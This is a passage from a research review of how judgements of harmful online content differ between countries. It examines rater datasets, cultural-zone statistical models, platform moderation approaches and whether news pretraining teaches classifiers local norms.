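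The defence that local models need only local data also fails for the Kenyan podcast model, because its accuracy tests and nearly all its labels were Western. Calling the model Kenyan implies that it suits Kenya, so people who accept this defence should object to it as much as critics of WEIRD sampling would.

### Country is not the main source of error

A third position is that critics have picked the wrong variable. This is an inference from the results of several researchers, none of whom states it in full.

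Part of the case is that people in the same country disagree a great deal. The raters in the Spanish xenophobia project were all Latin American and reached only moderate agreement. FanarGuard's three raters also agreed only moderately, and Fatehkia and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to debatable topics and raters' discomfort with sensitive questions. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society, one of whom thought that people could never fully agree on what is toxic.

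National averages also hide large minorities. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) report that 60% of Germans and 31% of Libyans answered "quite a lot" when a survey asked how much confidence they had in government organisations such as the police. Many Germans therefore did not give the typical German answer, while many Libyans did.

Some harms may also look much the same everywhere. Chan and colleagues found that their American model scored incitement to harm similarly whether it came from home or abroad, although its scores for hate content differed considerably between the two. One of Blackwell's participants said a platform should ban child sexual abuse material even if a group of users thought it acceptable. American labels might work well in Kenya for categories like these. *Many Labs 2* offers some indirect support, since it found only modest variation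 between its samples, though these were mostly students and online workers.

The last part of the case concerns how a model's values are measured. Atari and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both infer them from the model's answers to survey questions. Zhou and colleagues used the same wording for every model, which makes the models comparable but can't show whether another wording would have produced different values. If small changes to the question alter the answers, the finding that a model is WEIRD may be of little use in predicting how it will moderate.

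However, nationality can still matter when individual differences are larger than national ones. Suppose 70% of people in country A find a post offensive and 40% in country B do. Two random people from A will disagree 42% of the time, two from B 48%, and one from each 54%. Disagreement is only 6 to 12 percentage points higher between the countries than within them, yet most people in A find the post offensive and most people in B don't. Hiring more raters in A averages out their individual differences, but most people in B will still disagree with the resulting label.

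### Matching local norms is the wrong aim

The arguments so far assume that a classifier should agree with people in the country where a platform uses it, but human rights give a reason to doubt this. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of New Zealanders said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with only 23% of people in Tajikistan. A classifier that matched majority opinion in each country might let through posts that excuse domestic violence where support for it is highest.

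Zhou and colleagues tested whether less WEIRD models are more likely to produce such views. They gave World Values Survey questions to five language models and, for each model, ranked countries by how closely its answers matched the population's. They then correlated each ranking with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD traits. A correlation of zero means the model's answers do not tilt towards countries with that trait.

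To look for conflicts with human rights, they had three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) compare each answer with the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and of charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two models classified it as one. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers against the Universal Declaration by hand, and an expert settled their disagreements. The models' classification was correct for 91% of these answers.

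| Model | Average WEIRD tilt | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asia | Arab world | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The tilt in the table is the mean of each model's five correlations, and the percentages are the shares of answers that violated each document. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures are correct as percentage-point differences from GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 was just as WEIRD as GPT-4, and its rate under the Universal Declaration was only 0.1 points below Qwen's. Llama-3 did worse than Qwen despite being more WEIRD. If WEIRDness and violations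 were unrelated, five models would still fit the claimed pattern at least this closely about 12% of the time.

The pattern reverses under the Southeast Asian declaration, where the two less WEIRD models average 14.0% and the other three average 15.3%. The models also differ in ability and safety training, and either difference might explain GPT-4's low rates. All five models are now old.

Some of the violations are doubtful as well. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates "in this country" are prevented from running. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the assessors counted this as a violation of political rights, although the answer describes elections without approving of them. Even GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. The study is therefore only weak evidence that making a model less WEIRD makes it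 worse on human rights. The survey answers from Tajikistan and New Zealand are better evidence that local norms and human rights can conflict.

Local labels can also encode what a government wants. Twitter blocked posts in single countries mainly because a government or court demanded it. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, including many that Twitter had blocked in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. They trained classifiers to predict in which of the five countries, if any, Twitter had blocked a tweet. The two best scored about 93 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

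The team then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the blocked tweets by topic. The largest category was harmful content, such as racism and hate speech, in Germany and France, and political content in India and Turkey. One tweet blocked in India accused the country of using cluster bombs against civilians in Kashmir.

These labels show what states demanded, which may be far from what most residents thought, and English tweets are a poor sample of debate in Turkey or Russia. The classifiers still learned the pattern. A high score for India meant a model accurately reproduced Indian censorship, but a reader could not tell this from skill at finding harmful posts by looking at the score alone.

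FanarGuard raises a milder version of the worry. To generate answers that might clash with Arab norms, Fatehkia and colleagues told language models to reflect Western liberal values, including individual rights, free expression and gender equality. Judging models scored each answer separately, so these answers did not automatically count as misaligned. But the topics included male guardianship, inheritance and homosexuality, and the filter probably learned to give low scores to many answers that defended equal rights.

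Fatehkia and colleagues could reply that their two scores let each developer decide how much weight to give culture. That design is sensible, but the scores are not fully separate, because the models were also instructed to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when judging harmlessness.

### A global standard is also somebody's

If local norms are a poor guide, a platform could apply one set of rules everywhere. The usual objection is that the people who write those rules have norms of their own. One of Blackwell's participants said that people in the United States write most platform policies, although most users live elsewhere. Another said that what counts as an intimate image differs between Saudi Arabia and Finland. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) argues that presenting such choices as universal safety makes one culture's norms look natural, so people are less likely to notice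 the bias.

General-purpose models make choices of this kind too. Yadav and colleagues sent 1,360 questions about politically sensitive subjects in China to a Chinese model, from DeepSeek, and an American one, GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 47% of them and GPT-4o-mini refused 41%. DeepSeek's model refused more questions about political movements and leaders, while GPT-4o-mini refused more about religious freedom and organised crime.

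This reply is stronger against platform rules than against human rights. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, found that platforms left caste-based harassment of Tamil users online because their American policies did not list caste. The Universal Declaration grants its rights to everyone regardless of birth, so the American rule fell short of both the human rights standard and what these users wanted. A defender of human rights can agree that platform rules are parochial and add that Asian, Arab and African governments have signed charters with many of the same principles.

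But someone has to interpret a charter to apply it to individual posts, and where that person comes from may affect their interpretation. When two researchers on Zhou's team checked answers by hand, they agreed on 88% of them. They disagreed, for example, about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a personal preference.

Some of Blackwell's participants concluded that a company should stop looking for neutral rules and openly choose its values. Others put more weight on procedure, because users may accept a decision they dislike if they respect how the company reached it.

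Shahid and colleagues go further, arguing that better sampling would leave the same companies in charge. They use the idea of coloniality, that colonial relations of power can outlast colonial rule. In their account, languages such as Quechua lack data partly because colonial governments suppressed them. Companies now collect posts from speakers of these languages while restricting local researchers' access to the data. Shahid and colleagues also cite reporting that Meta spent 87% of its budget against misinformation on the United States, home to about 10% of its users.

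A Kenyan researcher they interviewed had developed a labelling scheme for ethnic hate speech that relies on "us versus them" stories. Twitter left such posts online, and the researcher concluded that the company must define hate speech differently. Having good Kenyan labels did not change the rule. Elswah and colleagues likewise found that moderators had little power to change a policy, even when they were the company's experts in the language. Hiring more Kenyan raters would improve a classifier's estimate of how Kenyans apply a rule, but it would not give Kenyans any say in what the rule should be.

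This is a strong argument about fairness, which is separate from accuracy because a classifier can apply an unjust rule accurately. Giving local people more power also requires deciding which local people get it. Shahid and colleagues themselves mention the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, where moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced which posts counted as ethnic hate speech.

### Global, local and multi-country rules

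Platforms have taken three approaches to this problem, according to Elswah and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. They compared moderation in the same four languages that Shahid's team studied, surveying 562 social media users and interviewing moderators, company staff and activists.

| Approach | Used by | Main advantage | Main drawback |
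|---|---|---|---|
| Global: largely the same rules for everyone | Meta, X, YouTube | Easier to apply, and may help resist government pressure | Misses local harms such as caste abuse |
| Local: some rules vary by region or country | TikTok, Reddit, Quora, ShareChat | Takes account of cultural differences | Can silence people who challenge local norms |
| Multi-country: one language, with rules for each country | JamiiForums | Fits each country's laws, culture and usage | Hard to run on a large scale |

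TikTok's moderators gave the clearest examples of local rules. They would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. Kenyan users could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, while Tanzanian users could not. Such rules accommodate differences between countries, but Elswah and colleagues warn that they can suppress speech about women's rights, LGBTQ+ issues and politics.

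JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, relies mainly on human moderators and assigns them content in their native language. Elswah and colleagues report high satisfaction among its users. But the platform has only about three million users, so its success may owe as much to its size as to its rules. The study has no error rates for any of the three approaches, so it can't show which is the most accurate.

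The country a label comes from can be misleading. Under global rules, a label from Tunisia records how a Tunisian applied a largely American policy. TikTok designs its rules so that the same video can violate them in one country and be acceptable in another. This creates concept shift even if viewers in both countries would react alike.

The moderator and the content may also come from different countries. Tunisians reviewed posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans reviewed most of the Swahili content from Tanzania as well as English posts from the United States, Britain and Canada. A dataset of "Kenyan labels" could contain Kenyan judgements of Canadian posts. Some of TikTok's moderators said they often forgot which interpretation applied to which region, and their mistakes could look like cultural disagreement in the data.

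### Three questions of fact and one of values

Evidence could settle much of this dispute. The first step is to measure how much judgements of harmful content differ between countries, after allowing for disagreement within each one. If the differences are small, labels from a few countries may be good enough for many others, as those who doubt that country matters much suggest.

The answer also depends on whether models learn from a country's news what people there find unacceptable, or only which names and topics they discuss. If models learn only the names and topics, one trained on Kenyan news and Western labels recognizes more Kenyan references but still classifies content by Western standards.

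The remaining factual question is how much accuracy classifiers lose in countries missing from their training data. A large loss would mean that the narrow sample does practical damage, whatever its cause. A small loss would weaken the claim that the WEIRD problem carries over, but only if people in those countries had labelled the test content.

None of this settles which standard a label should be judged by. The main candidates are the platform's policy, local norms and human rights, and the correct label for a post can differ between them. A caste insult in Tamil is acceptable under a policy that omits caste but is discrimination under human rights principles, and local opinion may well divide along caste lines. The same classifier could therefore score well against one standard and badly against another on the same posts. Anyone who reports its accuracy has chosen a standard, if only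 by choosing who labels the posts.

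## How much judgements of harmful content differ between countries

People in different countries judge harmful content differently, but most of the disagreement comes from differences between individuals, even within the same country. Knowing where raters come from only slightly helps predict how strict they will be. But on some posts, most people in one part of the world object and most people elsewhere don't, and a classifier trained on labels from a few countries can misjudge those posts. Estimates of how common such posts are depend heavily on the counting method.

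### Eight datasets that record where raters come from

In the broadest analysis so far, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that report raters' geography as well as demographics such as age and gender. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified, so for most safety datasets nobody can check whether raters in different places disagreed.

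The comparison between countries uses the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places each country on two scales according to its residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The map also groups countries into cultural zones, and countries in the same zone need not be neighbours. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

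Saakyan and colleagues then fitted a multilevel model, a regression that separates several sources of variation at once:

rating = baseline + demographics + cultural zone + rater effect + item effect + error

The baseline is a starting value. The demographic term adds a fixed amount for the rater's age group, gender and, where the dataset has it, ethnicity. The zone term does the same for the rater's cultural zone. The rater effect is how much stricter or more lenient a person is than others with the same background. Including it keeps one very strict person who rated hundreds of items from making a whole zone look strict. The item effect is how harmful people generally find the item. The error is whatever remains, such as one person's unusual reaction to one post.

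They fitted the model with and without the zone term. Including it improved the predictions by more than chance would explain in six of the eight datasets. But zone explained little of why some raters are stricter than others, reducing the variance of the rater effects by only 4.64% on average.

One dataset, CulturalFrames, raises that average with a reduction of 18.5%, and the median is about 2.7%. Its raters from each culture judged a separate set of AI-generated images for stereotypes, so higher ratings from one culture could mean that its raters were stricter or that its images were more stereotyped.

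In D3, the largest dataset, raters from the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale of offensiveness than raters from the English-speaking zone. Within a zone, raters' strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. If one picked a rater at random from each of these two zones, the one from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the zones did not differ.

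In two datasets, the zone term did not improve the model. One is DIVE, in which people living in the United Kingdom and the United States rated AI-generated images. The raters were born in 50 countries, and the zone of their birthplace predicted their ratings when the model included no other background information. It added nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender, probably because ethnicity and birthplace overlap so much.

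In the other study, *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues asked online volunteers to rate 300 posts from an existing hate speech dataset. The dataset's labels had a correlation of 0.70 with ratings by people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, but only 0.39 with ratings by people from Latin American or African-Islamic countries. This gap is weaker evidence that the labels are WEIRD than it seems, because the English-speaking group gave 4,025 ratings, about 13 per post, while the Latin American group gave 65 in total. Averaging 13 ratings cancels out many individual quirks, so the English-speaking group would have had the higher correlation even if the two groups held identical views.

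### Items that only one group objects to

The zone term measures whether a zone's raters are stricter in general. To find items that people judge differently, Saakyan and colleagues split the map into four quadrants, one for each combination of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe.

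Items often had only a handful of raters per quadrant, so a majority vote would be unreliable. Saakyan and colleagues instead estimated the probability that most people in the quadrant would object. They started from a uniform prior, which treats every objection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before anyone has rated the item. If *k* of *n* raters object, the distribution of objection rates becomes Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), and the probability that most people would object is the share of that distribution above 50%.

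One comment in D3 asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to wise up. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The probability that a majority would object is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, in the first quadrant and 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984, in the second. The sensitivity score is the probability that the second quadrant objects and the first does not:

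0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98

If other quadrants had also rated the comment, one would multiply by the probability that each does not object. An item counts as sensitive if its score is above 0.5.

Six datasets had enough overlap between quadrants for this analysis, and on average 10.5% of their items were sensitive. The average falls to 3.4% if the score must exceed 0.7, and to 0.4% if it must exceed 0.9. The share of sensitive items was lowest, at two of 66, in a dataset where people in eight countries rated how upsetting they found different kinds of harmful content. This fits the view that people in most places recognise the same broad categories of harm.

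A classifier trained on Western labels may miss content that only people elsewhere object to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, which supplied most of the podcast labels, are all in the secular, self-expression quadrant. That quadrant was the only one to object to 209 of the 915 sensitive items. A pool of raters drawn only from that quadrant would probably have called the other 706 safe. The traditional, survival quadrant, which includes India, was the lone objector most often, with 484 items.

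The definition of a sensitive item may count mild objections, because any rating above the lowest point on the scale in D3 and DIVE was treated as a judgement that the item was unsafe. It excludes items that two quadrants accept and two reject. Saakyan and colleagues write that a lack of cultural diversity could cause about 10% of unsafe items to go unnoticed, but their figure is a share of all items. As a share of unsafe items, it would be higher.

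The 10% figure is also not an estimate for everyday content, because an ordinary day's posts or podcasts would contain far fewer borderline cases than D3. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024, *D3CODE*) chose half of D3's comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree on them, and another 40% mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

### Small average differences and a tenth of items

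Zone can explain so little about raters even though a tenth of the items divide the quadrants, because the zone term adds the same amount to every rating from a zone. Suppose people in one zone are more offended by insults to religion and people in another by insults to soldiers. Their average ratings over many posts could be identical, which would make the zone term zero, even though they disagree about every post of either kind. The model has no term for how people in a zone react to a particular kind of post, so it counts this disagreement as error.

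The sensitivity score also depends on whether more than half of a group objects to a post. If 55% of people in one quadrant object and 45% in another do, opinion is almost the same in both, but a majority objects only in the first.

Some items were probably labelled sensitive by chance. If two groups of five raters were drawn from populations in which exactly 30% of people object to a post, the formula would still label the post sensitive about 19% of the time. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, this falls to 3%. If only 10% of people objected, it would happen less than 2% of the time even at the lower threshold. Chance therefore matters most for divisive posts, and these datasets contain many of them.

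Larger groups of raters reduce the problem. Of the four datasets in the table below, DICES-990 has the most raters per item. Its raters, in India and the United States, judged 990 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The other three datasets are DIVE, D3 and CREHate, which is a collection of social media posts rated in five countries.

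| Dataset | Average raters per item | Sensitive, score above 0.5 | Sensitive, score above 0.7 | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 52 | 13.1% | 7.5% | 57% |
| DIVE | 32 | 13.9% | 5.6% | 41% |
| D3 | 30 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 31% |
| CREHate | 26 | 11.1% | 2.6% | 23% |

Among these four datasets, those with more raters per item have a larger share of sensitive items that pass the stricter threshold. Chance could explain this pattern if it produced many of the cases in the smaller groups of raters, but larger groups also make real differences easier to confirm.

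The result for DICES-990 is therefore the most convincing of the four. Indian raters alone objected to 107 of its 130 sensitive conversations, and American raters alone objected to the other 23. Even so, the ratings that Saakyan and colleagues analysed came from just 119 people, who each rated hundreds of conversations, so a few unusually strict raters in India could have changed the majority judgement on many of them.

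### Five English-speaking countries

A more direct way to allow for chance is to put raters into random groups, regardless of nationality, and see how often the groups disagree. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* with CREHate, a set of 1,580 posts in English. Some of the posts were found with slurs and group names that people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa had suggested. Five raters from each of these countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hate or not, and each country's label was the majority vote of its raters.

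All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom. Lee and colleagues then repeatedly drew two random groups of five ratings from each post's 25. These groups agreed on about 81% of the posts.

Random groups of raters disagreed on 19% of posts and countries on 21.2%, so most of the apparent disagreement between countries would have arisen anyway. The average gap is small, but the gap for Singapore and South Africa, which disagreed on 26%, is far too large to be chance. The comparison also somewhat understates the effect of country, because each random group mixed nationalities. British and Australian raters agreed with each other more than the random groups did.

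Singapore stood out most, but it was also the only country where Lee and colleagues recruited raters through a service called Tictag. They recruited the American raters on Amazon's marketplace and the rest on Prolific, a site for paid studies. They acknowledge that the people on each platform may differ, so Singapore may have stood out partly because of who uses Tictag.

Lee and colleagues also looked at why countries disagreed. Two of them read 400 of the disputed posts and assigned each a likely reason. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective matters such as personal views on a divisive topic. Some posts needed local knowledge, such as a sarcastic question about the repeal of "377A", which is hard to understand without knowing that this was Singapore's law against sex between men.

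This supports Baumard and Sperber's doubt that different answers always reveal different norms. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers inferred the reasons from the posts and did not ask the raters.

### What moral values explain that country does not

The D3 dataset contains individual people's ratings of offensiveness. To build it, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 items, mostly English-language comments from social media, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment. Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral values, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual degradation).

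On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings were lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and nearby countries), at 0.80, and highest in Latin America (1.13) and the Arab region (1.19). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status. Half of the participants were given a definition of extremely offensive language. The regions differed slightly less in that half, but still significantly, so people in different regions applied the same definition differently.

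Individual differences explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, about 11 times as much as country (2.9%) and region (0.7%) combined. The later analysis by Saakyan and colleagues also found that place accounted for little of the overall variation.

Moral values help explain some of those individual differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and those who scored one point above it on purity rated them 0.05 points more offensive. Both results compare people within the same country, so differences between countries can't explain them. Care and purity also accounted for a small part of the differences between regions.

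Davani and colleagues found that a country's average care score did not have a statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence that national values don't matter. The estimated effect, 0.27 points, was larger than that of an individual's own care score, but it was very imprecise because there were only 21 countries.

Participants in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to find fewer comments offensive. If that holds more widely, a classifier trained on WEIRD labels would miss content that people elsewhere find offensive more often than it would flag content they accept. But the trend was significant only after Davani and colleagues removed China, where people gave by far the lowest ratings. More than two thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country, so their low ratings may reflect who was recruited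 more than attitudes in China as a whole.

For many individual comments, whether raters come from a WEIRD country also doesn't predict whether they find the comment offensive. For example, most raters in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab region found one comment about transgender athletes and feminism offensive, while most in Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere and the Indian region did not.

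### Disagreement within countries

Country explains little of the variance, which implies that people from the same country often disagree, and several datasets show this directly. In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is roughly chance. Agreement was 0.14 among North Americans and 0.11 between North Americans and people from other regions. People in the Sinosphere agreed no more with one another than with outsiders. Agreement was low everywhere, partly because of how the team chose the comments.

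They also sorted the participants into six groups with similar moral values. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. The highest figure was above that of every region and the lowest was below that of every region, so people with similar moral values do not always agree more than people from the same region.

Age and gender were less informative. *GRASP* (2023) applies similar measures to D3 and reports agreement of 0.110 among women and 0.108 between women and everyone else. People aged 30 to 50 agreed with one another less than with people of other ages.

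Differences between demographic groups can also vary by region. In Saakyan and colleagues' model of D3, women in the English-speaking zone rated comments 0.26 points higher than men of the same age group, while women in the Confucian zone rated them about 0.28 points lower. A sample with too many men would therefore make the English-speaking zone look more lenient than it is and the Confucian zone look stricter. D3 was the only one of the eight datasets in which the effect of demographics clearly differed between zones, but it was also the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone.

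Aroyo and colleagues collected a second dataset, DICES-350, to study such differences within a single country. They had 104 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations. By one measure, Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other racial groups did, and by two others, white raters did. In CREHate, labels also differed significantly by the raters' race, gender and level of education, so the labels a company collects in the United States depend on which Americans it asks.

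### Countries as stand-ins for culture

Many researchers object that a country is a crude proxy for a culture. Singapore has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, and people of different castes in India may react differently to the same insult. Grouping countries into quadrants by two scales from a values survey simplifies further. Saakyan and colleagues note that their quadrants can combine quite different societies, such as those of the Confucian and Orthodox European zones.

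Saakyan and colleagues' results depended on how they grouped countries. The map places Singapore and South Africa in the same zone, although they were the two countries that agreed least in CREHate. When Saakyan and colleagues used only zones to predict the CREHate labels, they found no significant effect, but they found one when they used quadrants. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of their own conversations with chatbots, zones had a significant effect and quadrants did not. A researcher who tried only one grouping could therefore have concluded from one of these datasets that culture made no difference.

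Saakyan and colleagues accept that country-based proxies risk oversimplifying culture, but they defend them as a necessary and pragmatic starting point. None of the datasets records which culture raters feel they belong to. Where they had a choice of proxies, they compared them and found, for example, that country of birth predicted ratings in DIVE but nationality did not. Lee and colleagues defend country-based proxies similarly and call for studies of ethnic groups within countries.

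This reply is reasonable, because grouping unlike people together usually hides differences between groups, so the differences that remain visible are probably real. Like many participants in *Many Labs 2*, the raters were also online workers or volunteers who could read English, so they may be more alike than the populations they come from.

However, real differences between countries are not necessarily cultural. Recruitment platforms and age profiles varied between countries, and understanding of English probably did too. Participants in D3 could say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, and those in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere about 2%. People in Ghana or Vietnam are unlikely to have understood English-language comments better than people in the United States. They may have been more reluctant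 to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings were guesses.

The cause of a difference between countries may matter less to a platform than to a psychologist. A classifier's errors on posts in Singapore are a problem for the platform whether they come from Singaporean values or Singaporean slang, although the remedies differ.

### Language models in place of raters

Hiring raters in many countries is expensive, so developers might prefer to have a language model imitate them. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to predict whether raters from each quadrant would judge an item unsafe. They also described the quadrants' values to Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano and asked them to answer as raters from each quadrant.

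Saakyan and colleagues compared four small models with a baseline rule that calls every item unsafe. The models beat the rule on CREHate and DICES-990 but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. They conclude that current models do not reliably stand in for human raters. Larger models may do better. Some of the errors may also come from the human labels, since as few as three people could decide a quadrant's verdict, and three others might have decided differently.

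Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier test. GPT-4, now an old model, matched the American labels in CREHate 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. When they asked it whether a post was hateful in Singapore, its accuracy on the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%.

Models may be more useful for choosing which items people should rate. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and DeBERTa to distinguish culturally sensitive comments in D3 from comments that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma had an F1 score of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, compared with 0.67 for calling every comment sensitive, and only Gemma's improvement over that baseline was statistically significant. Half of the test comments were sensitive, a much higher share than in any real collection, so a larger share of the comments the models select in practice would be false alarms. Models trained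 on D3 also did poorly at finding sensitive items in CREHate and DICES-990, so a developer with a new kind of content would first need raters from several cultures to label some of it.

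## Whether news articles teach a model local norms

National news can help a classifier with posts that people in different countries judge differently only if the articles contain information about what people find unacceptable and the model learns it. There is little evidence that this happens. In experiments, media text has changed models' political answers and slightly changed which hateful posts a classifier gets wrong. But most of these experiments measured political opinions, and the main one on hate speech compared left-wing and right-wing American media, not news from different countries.

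### Names, ways of speaking and norms

A month of a country's news could teach a model which people and topics are being discussed there, how people speak, or what they consider harmful. Each kind of knowledge would correct different errors.

Recognizing local names and events helps a model identify what a post is about. A model trained on Singaporean news might connect "377A" with the law against sex between men, and so catch a sarcastic attack it would otherwise miss. It might also stop flagging harmless posts that mention an unfamiliar name next to a violent word. News is a good source of this knowledge, although the knowledge goes out of date quickly.

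Slang and local insults cause similar errors, but news teaches a model less about them than podcasts and social media posts do, because journalists mostly write in standard language. An Argentine newspaper would seldom print "pingo" in its sexual sense.

Learning local norms can change a model's score for a post it already understands. Suppose a Kenyan and an American both understand a joke about a preacher, and only the Kenyan objects. A model that had learned the Kenyan norm would give the joke a higher score, while learning more names or slang would not change the score.

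*LLM-C3MOD* (2025), which describes a system for moderating hate speech across cultures, suggests that people have these difficulties too. Moderators from outside Korea struggled with local knowledge, Korean internet culture and differences in cultural sentiment. Indonesian and German participants reached 78% accuracy on Korean hate speech when they had background notes on the posts and help from language models. Notes can supply missing knowledge, but an outsider who fully understands a post may still disagree with Koreans about whether it is hateful.

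The podcast platform's method seems unlikely to teach norms, because news articles aren't labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and those judgments came only later, from the moderators. If American moderators had labelled jokes about preachers acceptable, the classifier would have learned to accept them, whatever news it had been trained on. The news could still influence the classifier indirectly, by making some distinctions easier for it to draw or by affecting its scores for posts unlike any in the labelled data. Even then, the model may have learned only which words occur together, such as "Allahu Akbar" and "terrorism".

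### Partisan media and hate speech detection

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether the political leaning of a model's training text changes its errors. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from American news and from Reddit, making six collections of about the same size. They removed potentially hateful content and trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, further on each collection. They then fine-tuned the left-leaning and right-leaning versions on the same labelled posts with the same settings. These versions differed only in the partisan text, whereas the podcast models differed in both news and labels.

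Overall performance barely changed. On one of two hate speech datasets, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on acceptable posts) was 88.75% after left-leaning news and 88.45% after right-leaning news. RoBERTa without either scored 88.74%. The differences were larger for posts about particular groups, some of which are shown here with scores out of 100:

| Group targeted | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
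|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

The left-news model was better at detecting hate against women and six minority groups, and the right-news model at detecting hate against Christians, men and white people. The largest gap was 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups, but the right-leaning Reddit model had the lowest score of the four on hate against men. They give no margins of error for individual groups, but the margins for overall accuracy are between 0.2 and 0.7 points, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

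Even if the pattern is real, it could have two explanations. Left-leaning outlets may condemn racism more, and the model may have learned to reflect that attitude. Or they may write about racism more often, which would make the model better at recognising it. Feng and colleagues matched the collections for size, but partisan outlets also choose different stories. Telling these explanations apart would require left-leaning and right-leaning articles about the same events.

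The small effect may not carry over to the podcast models. Feng and colleagues trained each classifier on 76,736 labelled posts, about 13 times as many labels as the podcast models had, and earlier training may matter more when labels are scarce. But they also found that training on news changed RoBERTa's apparent politics less than training on Reddit did. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives social and economic scores from −10 to 10, its social score moved by an average of 0.64 points after training on news and 1.60 after training on Reddit.

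A shift of 0.64 is small for this test. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed its scoring and found that random answers would give social scores with a variance of 1.54, or a standard deviation of about 1.24, which is nearly twice the shift from news. They also gave the test to eight newer models in 300 variations and found that the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected the scores.

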